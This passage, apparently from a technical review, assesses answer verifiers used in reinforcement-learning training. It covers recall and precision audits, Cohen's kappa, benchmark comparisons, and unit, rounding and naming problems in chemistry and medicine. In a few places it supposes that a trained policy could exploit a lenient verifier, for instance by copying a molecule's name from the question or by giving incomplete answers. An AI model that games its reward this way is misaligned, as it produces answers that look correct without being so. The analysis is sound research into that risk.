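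Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on the two reasoning models and was higher on the two weaker models. The researchers suggest that only strong models solve the hardest questions, whose answers are often complicated expressions that rules handle badly. If so, recall falls because more of a strong model's correct answers are to questions the checker handles badly, even though the checker is no worse on any particular question.

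This is a concern for RLVR, which aims to make the policy stronger. However, the experiment compares finished models from different families. Reasoning models may also write their final answers differently, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of model strength.

In a smaller comparison, *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used only human judges to assess a rule-based method and a language-model checker on 100 responses from each of four open models. The rule-based method, which usually took the last number in a response as its answer, had slightly higher precision and lower recall. Taking the last number is a crude rule, so this result is weak evidence of how a good parser would perform.

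### Recall in other subjects

Rule-based checkers do much worse on questions outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues repeated their test on WebInstruct-Verified, the web questions used to train General-Reasoner. Recall was 35% for the VERL checker, 47% for Math-Verify and 58% for Qwen-Math, so even the best of the three rejected 42% of correct answers. Precision stayed at 98% or above.

Ma and colleagues, who built the collection, report a still lower figure. A rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted as correct, while General-Verifier accepted 78.7%.

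They also broke the results down by type of answer and by subject:

- Rules missed the most correct answers when the answer was a list or a string of text.
- They failed on some multiple-choice questions too, because the model had written out the content of an option instead of its letter.
- General-Verifier had a particularly large advantage in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms.
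- The gap was smaller in economics, where more of the questions were multiple choice.

The result for economics reflects how people wrote the economics questions in this collection. An open question about why a tax reduces output would probably be as hard for a rule-based checker to grade as any other question whose answer is a sentence.

The 78.7% is weaker evidence than it looks. General-Verifier learned from Gemini's labels, so the test partly measures how well it reproduces them. And because the sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, a verifier that accepted every answer would have scored 100%.

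The 22.2% figure doesn't have the first problem, since nobody trained the rules on Gemini's verdicts, but it does depend on those verdicts being right. Suppose, as a harsh assumption, that every answer General-Verifier rejected was wrong and every answer the rules accepted was right. Then 78.7% of the sample would be correct. Even if Gemini had made that many errors, the rules would have accepted only 28% of the correct answers (22.2 of every 78.7) and rejected the other 72%.

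### Rewrites that need no judge

Every audit so far relies on a person or a language model to decide which answers are correct. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) instead rewrites reference answers in ways that cannot alter their meaning, such as adding a full stop after 1/2. The rewritten answer is still correct, so a checker that rejects it must be wrong. Other rewrites deliberately change the meaning to test for false positives.

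Xin used 4,990 reference answers: 2,990 from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, and 2,000 created to cover forms that are rare in those sets, such as intervals. With 43 kinds of rewrite and four checker configurations, the audit produced 307,420 verdicts. The table shows how many of the equivalent rewrites each configuration accepted.

| Configuration | Accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
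| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify reading LaTeX, its default | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

The string normaliser, the simplest program, scored highest partly because Xin scored each configuration only on the answer forms it is meant to handle. This excluded sets and unreduced fractions from the normaliser's score, and it rejected every equivalent rewrite of those. Including them lowers its acceptance rate to about 87%, roughly the same as the cascade's. The same correction lowers the rate for Math-Verify's plain-expression setting to about 42%.

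Unlike the others, the cascade never rejected a correct rewrite that it judged, but it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct rewrites. This may affect a policy in training the same way a rejection does, since a program that treats a crash as a failed check gives the answer no reward.

The cascade also has a bug that produces false positives. It accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, presumably to allow for rounding, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. In the test, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. The other three configurations made no such mistakes.

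A tolerance of 0.01% is sensible for a measured length, but it rewards a miscount when the question asks how many ways there are to seat eight people. Rewriting questions to have integer answers, as *DAPO* did, would not prevent this.

### How much better settings would fix

In Xin's audit, the two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. The differences were larger for some answer formats. The LaTeX setting accepted 75.1% of answers that were still inside their box, while the plain-expression setting accepted 8.0%. For scientific notation, the figures were 100% and 0%. A paper that reports using Math-Verify without naming the setting omits a detail that could change its results a great deal.

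Math-Verify accepted 47% of correct answers in one audit of web questions and 22.2% in another. Its configuration may help explain the difference, but the two audits also used different judges and probably different answering models.

Simple fixes could remove many of the failures. If the LaTeX setting had ignored stray spaces, line breaks and final full stops, its acceptance rate in Xin's test would have risen from 79.9% to almost 99%. The gain in real training would be smaller, because whitespace and punctuation changes make up half of the test's rewrites but are less common in models' answers.

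For the same reason, the test's failure rates don't carry over to real answers. The LaTeX setting rejected 20% of the rewrites, while Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected only 5% to 12% of a real model's correct answers on mathematics. This counts against Xin, who calls the test's rates a lower bound on the rate for real outputs and cites the 38% figure as if it were a false-negative rate.

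The table below puts the main audits on a common scale, the share of correct answers that the checker rejected.

| Audit | Answers | Checker | Source of truth | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics | Prime Verifier | Two language models in agreement | About 10% (estimated) |
| Huang and colleagues | A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics | Three checkers | GPT-4o | 5% to 22% |
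| Huang and colleagues | The same model on web questions in many subjects | Three checkers | GPT-4o | 42% to 65% |
| Ma and colleagues | 50,000 answers in many subjects | Math-Verify | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% |
| Xin | Rewritten reference answers | Four configurations | Equivalence by construction | 5% to 46% |

On mathematics, rule-based checkers with a good parser reject roughly 5% to 12% of correct answers, and much of the error reported above that range is avoidable. In other subjects, the best of three checkers still failed to reward 42% of correct answers. More code could fix some of those failures. For example, a program that stored the text of each option could handle multiple-choice answers written out in full. Lists and phrases are harder because people can word them in too many ways to cover with rules written in advance.

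### What a fixed sample cannot show

All of these tests use a fixed set of answers, while a policy's answers change during training. Training rewards the policy for writing answers in forms that the checker accepts, which should reduce false negatives. But as the policy improves, it also solves harder questions with more complicated answers, which should increase them.

Xu and colleagues measured a checker's errors during training, which is rarely done. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard mathematics questions, using Prime Verifier to assign rewards, and then had language models recheck the responses. By the end of training, 46.7% of the questions had produced at least one false negative for one model and 50.5% for the other. These percentages are cumulative and can't fall, so their rise doesn't mean that the checker was getting worse.

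On average, about 20% of all responses were correct answers that the checker had rejected. Not every response was correct, so the false-negative rate must have been above 20%, at least double the estimate for the whole collection. One reason may be that the researchers picked questions on which other models had low pass rates. If a rule-based checker produced those pass rates, some of the questions may have looked hard only because the checker couldn't parse the answers.

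An average rate also doesn't show whether the mistakes are concentrated on the same questions. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and the policy gives four correct responses to a question. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the checker rejects all four is 1 in 10,000. If it instead rejects every correct response to certain questions, perhaps because the reference is a phrase, the chance is 1 in 10, and GRPO then gets no signal from the question.

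The errors of real checkers seem to be partly correlated across responses to the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between the failures of eight such responses, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. Early in the training runs of Xu and colleagues, Prime Verifier rejected every response to about half of the questions, while the language models did so for 35%. So on roughly one question in seven, the policy had found a correct answer and learned nothing from it. The difference narrowed later in training.

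Audits can also be skewed by how the questions were selected, since people who build training sets often leave out questions whose answers are hard to check, as Xu and colleagues point out. Recall on such a set will look better than recall on the questions a group might want to add next.

Audits of fixed samples give the weakest evidence about false positives. Cai and colleagues found none in a sample that probably contained about 190 wrong answers. By a standard rule of thumb, seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about $3/n$, which here is 1.6%. At that rate, in a run with 3.3 million responses, half of them wrong, the checker would reward about 26,000 wrong answers. If those answers shared a pattern, the policy could learn to produce it.

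## How accurate the verifiers are against human and stronger-model labels

Most of the audits in the previous section treated verdicts from GPT-4o or Gemini as ground truth, and larger models wrote most of the labels used to train small verifiers. Both practices assume that a strong model given the reference answer judges much as a careful person would. This assumption holds well for ordinary answers. There is less evidence for the answers that rules reject, which a hybrid verifier passes to its model, and verifiers make many more mistakes on them.

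### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can make a poor verifier look good. If 70 of 100 answers are wrong, a program that rejects everything agrees with a careful person on 70 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking away the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them accepts an answer:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Take these invented verdicts on 100 answers:

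| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Verifier rejects | 6 | 66 | 72 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two agree on 90 answers, so $p_o = 0.90$. By chance, both would accept $0.30 \times 0.28 = 8.4\%$ of answers and both would reject $0.70 \times 0.72 = 50.4\%$, so $p_e = 0.588$. Kappa is therefore $0.312 / 0.412$, or about 0.76, compared with 0 for the program that rejects everything.

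Kappa has two limits. It depends on the share of answers the judges accept, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80 if both accept half the answers but only 0.44 if both accept a tenth. It also doesn't distinguish between wrongly accepting an answer and wrongly rejecting one. Swapping the 4 and the 6 in the table would turn a verifier that errs towards rejecting into one that errs towards accepting, but kappa would stay the same.

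### Agreement with people

Su and colleagues first compared the verdicts of GPT-4o with those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that had labelled RM-7B's training data. Both models judged the same answers to 6,000 exam questions in many subjects and 9,000 school mathematics questions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.87 on the exam questions and above 0.85 on the mathematics, where anything over 0.81 is conventionally called "almost perfect". Taking the majority of up to ten Qwen verdicts per answer barely changed the result. Majority voting reduces random errors, so Qwen seems to make few of them, and the team used a single verdict per answer.

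People then judged 500 of the exam answers.

| Field | Answers | Qwen: kappa | Qwen: agreement | GPT-4o: kappa | GPT-4o: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 98 | 0.73 | 89.1% | 0.77 | 90.8% |
| Humanities | 21 | 0.98 | 99.0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 163 | 0.87 | 94.2% | 0.86 | 93.9% |
| Social sciences | 129 | 0.85 | 93.7% | 0.80 | 91.5% |
| Unclassified | 89 | 0.75 | 91.8% | 0.86 | 95.5% |
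| All | 500 | 0.83 | 92.9% | 0.83 | 93.2% |

The applied sciences, which include medicine and pharmacy, have the lowest kappa for both models on average. With 98 answers, though, the margin of error on Qwen's 0.73 is roughly 0.15 either way, so the gap between medicine and engineering may be partly luck. The near-perfect score in the humanities rests on 21 answers. (No single set of 21 verdicts can give 99.0% agreement, so that figure is either an average over several annotators or a mistake.)

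An overall kappa of 0.83 with 93% agreement implies that about three in ten of the answers were correct. If the 35 or so disagreements were all correct answers that Qwen rejected, its recall was about 78% and its precision 100%. If they were all incorrect answers that it accepted, those two figures are swapped. Su and colleagues don't report the split between these errors, which a reward designer would most want to know.

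GPT-4o did better in the check by Huang and colleagues, with an overall kappa of 0.93 on 200 answers from each of five sets. Kappa was between 0.94 and 0.96 on three of the mathematics sets, and 0.91 on both Skywork-OR1, the hardest mathematics set, and the web questions in other subjects. Part of the difference from 0.83 must come from the questions, since mathematical answers are less open to dispute than a phrase from a law exam. Part may come from the instructions. The two annotators, who were classmates, worked from the same prompt as GPT-4o, so they applied the same definition of a match and had less reason to disagree with it.

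### The answers that rules reject

Most cases in a random sample are easy, and even a rule-based checker does well on them. Math-Verify's kappa against GPT-4o on MATH is about 0.84, by a rough calculation from Huang and colleagues' figures. That would also count as "almost perfect" agreement, although about a quarter of the answers Math-Verify rejected there were correct.

In their most useful test, they excluded the easy cases by giving model-based verifiers only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. These answers all came from one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and they again treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The table compares those results with the same verifiers' recall on all the answers, averaged over the four mathematics sets.

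| Verifier | Recall, all answers | Recall, unaccepted answers | Precision, unaccepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 93% | 54% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% | 51% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 59% | 79% |
| Huang and colleagues' own trained verifier, 1.5B | 91% | 62% | 73% |
| xVerify, 3B | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 97% | 86% | 90% |

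Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trails General-Verifier by about four points on all answers, but by 35 on the answers that matter to a hybrid verifier. All six general models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, accepted between 49% and 59% of the correct answers, and on Skywork-OR1 the larger Qwen model accepted only 34%. A baseline that accepted answers at random caught 44% of the correct ones, but its precision was 17%, so the general models were cautious about accepting answers rather than guessing.

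GPT-4o's labels are least reliable on the correct answers that Math-Verify rejects. On MATH, its kappa of 0.95 is consistent with disagreeing with people on one or two answers in a hundred, while the correct answers that Math-Verify rejects are about four in a hundred. If GPT-4o's mistakes cluster among the hard cases, as seems likely, they could make up a large share of this group, which nobody checked by hand. GPT-4o also filtered the training data for the team's own verifier, which should have helped that verifier on this test. General-Verifier's lead is easier to believe because it learned from Gemini's labels and didn't have that advantage.

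The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes two results showing that verifiers are less accurate on harder items. On the hard items in the benchmark of Yan and colleagues, general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while the best systems lost about 8. In another study, a verifier without a reference answer wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A reference should narrow that gap, but false rejections harm training most when the problems are hard.

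### Answers that are mathematical objects

Newer general models are much better verifiers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on answers that are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Rule-based checkers often fail on these. In one of the paper's examples, they fail to match $-4ni$ with $-4in$, which differ only in the order of the symbols and the typesetting of $i$.

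Principia VerifyBench tests verifiers on answers where Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed. The answers came from two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers took 100 answers that only Math-Verify had accepted and 100 that only o3 had accepted. Two people from a pool of eight judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both people agreed, of which 75 were matches and 93 were non-matches. The paper mentions 13 model-based verifiers but gives results for nine.

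| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 6.0% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 93.2% |
| CompassVerifier, 3B | 81.5% | 90.7% | 65.3% |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | 88.7% | 93.8% | 80.0% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 91.7% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.5% | 92.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.6% | 95.8% | 92.0% |
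| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 97.2% | 92.0% |
| o3 | 94.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Math-Verify's 6% accuracy comes only from answers on which it and o3 disagreed, so it doesn't measure how accurate Math-Verify would be on the answers a policy writes. Exactly one of the two judges was right in each case, which means o3 was right about 94% of the time. Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and people confirmed that 88 of those were false positives. Audits of simpler answers had missed this problem, and Math-Verify's precision on ordinary mathematics is about 99%. Aggarwal and colleagues don't say how many answers they searched to find these cases, so the false-positive rate can't be calculated. But a designer who moves to matrices and piecewise functions can't assume that the answers the rules accept are correct, and a hybrid verifier never rechecks those answers.

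The general models at the bottom of the table are hard to tell apart, since only five cases separate Qwen3-4B from GPT-OSS-120B. They do beat the smaller trained verifiers, CompassVerifier and General-Verifier. The researchers put this down to low recall in the trained ones, which fits CompassVerifier but not General-Verifier, whose recall was as high as o3's. Its weakness was accepting non-matches. (Its precision and recall account for only 19 of its 29 errors, so the other ten were probably outputs with no usable verdict.)

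The selection favours any verifier that judges like o3, because the test excluded answers on which o3 and Math-Verify made the same mistake. The GPT-OSS models also judged answers they had written themselves. Dropping 32 cases on which people disagreed or were unsure made the test easier than the real pool. Even so, a four-billion-parameter model reached 93% recall on cases chosen for difficulty, far above the 51% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two tests use different questions, but the newer models' ability to reason before answering probably explains much of the gain.

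### Subject and input

Two groups published benchmarks called *VerifyBench* in 2025. The one by Yan and colleagues compares judging with and without a reference. The other, by Li, Li and colleagues, compares verifiers across four subjects, using university and competition questions. Its responses come from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They average 4,553 tokens and often change direction. Two annotators and a reviewer labelled each response, and agreement between annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.92.

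This table gives accuracy when the verifier read the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens.

| Verifier | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 9B | 82.8% | 96.2% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 90.9% |
| xVerify, 3B | 81.2% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 68.8% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 94.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.9% | 89.5% | 54.6% | 86.7% | 82.4% |
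| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.7% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 91.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 92.6% | 84.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |

Much of the apparent difference in difficulty between physics and mathematics comes from the share of answers that were correct. The published recall figures imply that this share was about 88% in physics, 36% in mathematics and 45% in biology. A program that accepted every answer would be 88% accurate in physics, slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One that rejected every answer would be 64% accurate in mathematics, about the same as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 55% accurate in biology, the same as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper doesn't report kappa, which would have shown this by correcting for chance agreement.

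The biology column also appears to rest on fewer questions than reported. Li and colleagues describe 3,989 questions, about 1,000 per subject, but the biology percentages are consistent with a set of 249, and the overall averages match only if biology has about a quarter of the weight of each other subject.

They also varied the input and the permitted length of the verdict. With verdicts limited to eight tokens, xVerify's nine-billion-parameter version scored 89.1% from the extracted answer and 91.0% from the full response, perhaps because the extra text clarifies ambiguous final answers. More text seems to have hurt the trained verifier of Huang and colleagues, which reasons before giving a verdict. Its recall was 94.0% on extracted answers and 86.4% on full responses. Verifiers that reason first produced no usable verdict within eight tokens, so anyone who caps the output that tightly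 to save money needs one that gives its verdict immediately.

Some of the benchmark's recall figures look less reliable than its accuracy figures, which are steadier. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in mathematics, recall is 92% under the short limit and 48% under the long one, while accuracy stays at 78%, even though the model answers directly and shouldn't need the longer limit. The recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are also swapped between the two settings, which looks like a copying error.

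### Whether verifiers accept too much

Gupta and Joshi, citing Cai and colleagues, report that one language-model verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500. This is the most quoted evidence that model-based verifiers are too lenient.

If these rates are defined as before, such a verifier would do badly at rechecking answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Suppose that 10 of every 100 rejected answers are correct. The verifier would accept about 8 of those 10, along with 30 of the 90 wrong ones, so nearly four in five of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

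Gupta and Joshi don't say what the percentages are shares of, so the verifier may have been worse than the figures suggest. They could be shares of all 500 answers in the set, since 33.6% and 16.2% of 500 are both whole numbers, 168 and 81. In that case the verifier was wrong on 249 of the 500 answers, about as often as a coin toss would be.

Other evidence is mixed, and General-Verifier's results show why. In the mathematics part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, its accuracy and recall imply that it accepted about 40% of the wrong answers. The precision and recall that Huang and colleagues measured on answers Math-Verify had not accepted imply that General-Verifier accepted about 2% of the wrong ones. Its developers had trained it to compare short extracted answers under its own prompt, but Li and colleagues gave it thousands of tokens of reasoning under xVerify's prompt. A wrong answer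 is much harder to reject when it comes in a long response that argues confidently for it and perhaps mentions the right answer along the way.

xVerify errs the other way on those same mathematics responses. Its three-billion-parameter version missed about 43% of the correct answers and accepted about 5% of the wrong ones. CompassVerifier's smallest version was similarly strict on Principia VerifyBench. Gupta and Joshi add the case of AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, though the wrong responses in that test were artificial corruptions and may have been easy to spot. On the other side, they cite a study in which most of the answers that divided a group of verifiers turned out to be wrong, so the lenient verifiers were usually the mistaken ones.

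Leniency depends on both the verifier and the kind of input it reads, so a developer has to measure it on the inputs the verifier will see in training. These rates also come from answers that nobody wrote to deceive the verifier, and accuracy on such answers is a weak guide to what happens once a policy starts optimising against it.

### Shared mistakes and small samples

When one model supplies both the training labels and the test labels, the test can't reveal that model's mistakes. Su and colleagues trained RM-7B to imitate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, trained policies on RM-7B's rewards, and then used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to grade the policies. If Qwen accepts some kind of wrong answer, RM-7B learns to reward it, the policy learns to write it, and Qwen marks it correct in the test. The 500 human judgements limit how common such answers could have been in that sample, but they cover Qwen and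 GPT-4o, and the paper has no human check of RM-7B.

Adding judges from other companies helps less than one might hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading models whose errors overlapped so much that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. By the standard formula for equally correlated votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

nine votes are worth two when the correlation $\rho$ is about 0.44. Suppose that two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong answer 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.44, both would do so about 5% of the time. This bears on TinyV's training labels, which relied on two models agreeing. The sample that Xu and colleagues read themselves is better evidence for those labels than the second model's vote.

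Shared mistakes may also explain why, on the exam questions in Su and colleagues' study, Qwen and GPT-4o agreed with each other slightly more (0.87) than either did with people (0.83), though the difference is within the margin of error.

Human labels are the remedy, but there are few of them. Su and colleagues first checked 100 answers, on which GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88 and Qwen 0.86. With 100 answers, changing a single verdict moves kappa by about 0.025, and both kappas fell when the sample grew to 500. Precision and recall require even more labels, because each uses only part of the sample. Estimating a false-positive rate of about 2% to within one percentage point requires roughly 750 wrong answers labelled by people, but Principia VerifyBench has 93.

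## Chemistry, medicine and economics: deciding when two answers are the same

A verifier with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem, but it still needs background knowledge to judge whether two answers match. It has to apply rounding conventions for measurements to accept 26.32 torr for 26.3 torr, and parse chemical notation to accept CCO for "ethanol". Comparing "atrial fibrillation" with "supraventricular tachycardia" requires some cardiology and probably the question as well.

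### Units and rounding in chemistry

In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter verifier that can run Python code and call a unit converter. One of their examples asks for the energy of a molecule's lowest empty orbital (LUMO). The reference is 5.48 × 10²² eV per mole, and the answer under review is −7.00 kJ/mol. The verifier sends 7.0 kJ/mol to the converter, gets back 4.37 × 10²² eV per mole, and rejects the answer.

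The verdict is right, but the model dropped the minus sign when it passed the number to the converter, which then did the arithmetic correctly. An answer of −8.78 kJ/mol would also have been converted to 5.48 × 10²², and the verifier might have accepted an energy with the wrong sign. The reference is also in an unusual unit, since chemists usually quote orbital energies per molecule. The same energy would then be 0.091 eV, but a converter that treats the mole as a separate unit can't convert between the two values unless someone divides by Avogadro's number.

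Rounding also causes problems. Under CoSineVerifier's prompt, two numbers count as equal if they agree after rounding to two decimal places. The table applies this rule to a pair from the prompt, the pressures from *General-Reasoner*, and an invented pair of concentrations.

| Reference | Answer | Equal to two decimal places? | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32/11 | 2.909 | Yes | Match |
| 26.3 torr | 26.32 torr | No | Match |
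| 0.0012 mol/L | 0.0034 mol/L | Yes, both are 0.00 | No match |

Chemists count significant figures, the digits that show how precise a number is, regardless of where the decimal point falls. The reference answer of 26.3 torr has three, and 26.32 rounds to it. A language model may well apply the two-decimal rule more sensibly than the table specifies, but then the model's judgment determines the reward instead of the written rule.

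The right tolerance also depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but can match in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. The same applies to missing units. CoSineVerifier's prompt accepts 16 for 16 km, which is reasonable if the question asks for kilometres. If it doesn't, the policy earns a reward for an incomplete answer.

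### Names, formulas and structure strings

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol is CCO, two carbons and an oxygen with the hydrogens left out, and OCC is the same molecule read from the other end. Chemistry software can convert all valid SMILES strings for a molecule to one standard form, so comparing two strings doesn't require a language model. Molecular formulas are less precise. C₂H₆O is the formula of both ethanol and dimethyl ether, so it would be a poor answer to a question about which product a reaction gives.

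A question in the benchmark that Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) published with *SCI-Verifier* asks for the SMILES string of N4-(3,4-difluorophenyl)-2-methyl-N6-prop-2-enylpyrimidine-4,6-diamine. The researchers had language models rewrite the reference answer in supposedly equivalent forms, and the paper prints four results:

- One is the reference string itself.
- One is a SMILES string for a different molecule, with three nitrogen atoms where the reference has four.
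- Two are names, one copied from the question and the other with its parts in a new order.

The names describe the right molecule, but they don't answer a question that gave the name and asked for the string. The human annotators treated two answers as equivalent if each could be converted into the other. Taken literally, that rule counts a copied name as correct, so a policy trained on it could earn rewards by copying the name from the question.

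Some of the examples in the rewriting prompts are debatable. For a reaction temperature of 80 °C, they include 353 K and 176 °F, but also "reflux", "room temperature" and "ice bath". Reflux means boiling the mixture under a condenser, so the temperature depends on the solvent (about 78 °C in ethanol and 111 °C in toluene). For a yield of 85%, the examples include 0.85, "high yield" and even "trace product", which normally means a barely detectable amount. Five language models screened out clearly invalid rewrites, and at least two people labelled each answer in the final test.

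Some chemistry questions have several right answers that are not equivalent. For example, a chemist could make benzyl alcohol by reducing benzaldehyde or by starting from benzyl chloride. If the reference lists the first route, a verifier that accepts the second is judging whether the chemistry works rather than matching answers. The reference was supposed to remove that harder task.

### Verifiers that calculate

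CoSineVerifier works in four steps:

1. It reads the question, the response and the reference, and decides whether it needs a tool.
2. If so, it writes a short program or names the units to convert.
3. A sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system, runs the program and returns the output.
4. The verifier reads the output and gives its verdict.

In a physics example, a block slides down a moving wedge, and the two expressions for the time it takes are

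$$\frac{8\sqrt{5+2.5\sqrt3}}{5} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1604\,(2+\sqrt3)}{505}}$$

A few lines of Python evaluate them as 4.89 and 3.44 seconds, which settles the matter without any algebra.

To teach this, Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 8,523 examples, about half of which used a tool, and then applied reinforcement learning. The reward for a correct verdict was 1.5 with a tool call and 1 without; for a wrong verdict, it was 0 with a tool call and −0.5 without. Calling a tool therefore adds half a point whether or not the call helps, although the researchers describe this as a reward for effective tool use.

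After this stage, 90.0% of verdicts that involved a tool were correct, up from 76.9%. Some of the gain could come from tool calls on easy cases that didn't need a tool.

SCI-Verifier writes a short chain of reasoning before its verdict and runs no code. Zheng and colleagues trained it first to imitate concise examples from larger models, then with reinforcement learning that penalized length. They also tried training it to imitate complete, much longer reasoning, but this lengthened the output without improving accuracy.

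The table compares accuracy on the hard part of Yan and colleagues' *VerifyBench* and on SCI-VerifyBench, the benchmark that contains the SMILES question. SCI-VerifyBench covers five areas with 500 items each, and the items were chosen partly because judges disagreed on them.

| Tested by | Verifier | Runs code | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, CoSineVerifier's starting point | No | 84.1% | 82.4% |
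| | o3 | No | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| | CoSineVerifier-Tool, 4B | Yes | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5 | No | 90.4% | 84.9% |
| | SCI-Verifier, 8B | No | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier's prompt | No | 90.5% | 86.8% |
| | The same, with AutoVerifier's code rules | Yes | 92.4% | 89.9% |

Comparisons between the three groups are unreliable. The 32-billion-parameter version of CompassVerifier scored 78.0% on SCI-VerifyBench when Zheng and colleagues tested it and more than 85% in the other two papers. For GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were 70.3% and 85.0%. These gaps are larger than most of the differences in the table. Prompts probably explain part of them, since Zheng and colleagues moved GPT-OSS-20B's score by almost eight points by changing the prompt.

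The best within-paper evidence that code helps comes from AutoVerifier, because the last two rows use the same model and prompt. Its code rules can accept an answer, reject it or abstain, and the model judges the answers on which they abstain. The system tests each proposed rule on 5,000 stored examples and discards it if it causes a new error. The rules added about three points on SCI-VerifyBench and cut calls to the model by about a third. CoSineVerifier's gain over its starting point is larger, but it combines tools with new training data and reinforcement learning, and Feng and colleagues report no version with the same training but without tools.

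In chemistry, the larger version of SCI-Verifier scored 80.6%, slightly above Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size (79.2%), but below GPT-5 (88.0%). It did much better than GPT-5 on rewritten answers in mathematics and physics, where GPT-5 scored below 50%. But SCI-Verifier had trained on other examples from the pipeline that produced the benchmark. The pipeline's prompts give the approximation $x - x^3/3!$ as an equivalent of $\sin x$, so part of SCI-Verifier's lead may come from learning the benchmark's conventions.

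A verifier can compute exactly and still be wrong if it makes the wrong comparison. Another of CoSineVerifier's examples asks for an RNA sequence that folds into a given shape. Many sequences can fold into the same shape, and SCI-VerifyBench's prompt for this kind of question lists such sequences as equivalent. But the verifier writes a program that compares the answer with the reference letter by letter, and rejects the answer because they differ. A better program would predict how the proposed sequence folds and compare the result with the given shape.

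### Medicine: other names and levels of detail

A medical verifier needs a large vocabulary. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are generic names for the same drug, and Tylenol is a brand name for it. Augmentin contains both amoxicillin and clavulanic acid, so "amoxicillin" is only part of the answer if the reference is Augmentin. Similar spelling doesn't show that two answers match, since hyperkalaemia (too much potassium in the blood) is the opposite of hypokalaemia (too little).

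Because there are so many aliases, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the verifier in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, when most work on reasoning still relied on exact matching. They began with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They removed short questions, questions that three small models all answered correctly, and questions that asked for an incorrect option or had several correct ones. GPT-4o then removed questions without a single clear answer and rewrote the rest without their options, which left 40,000.

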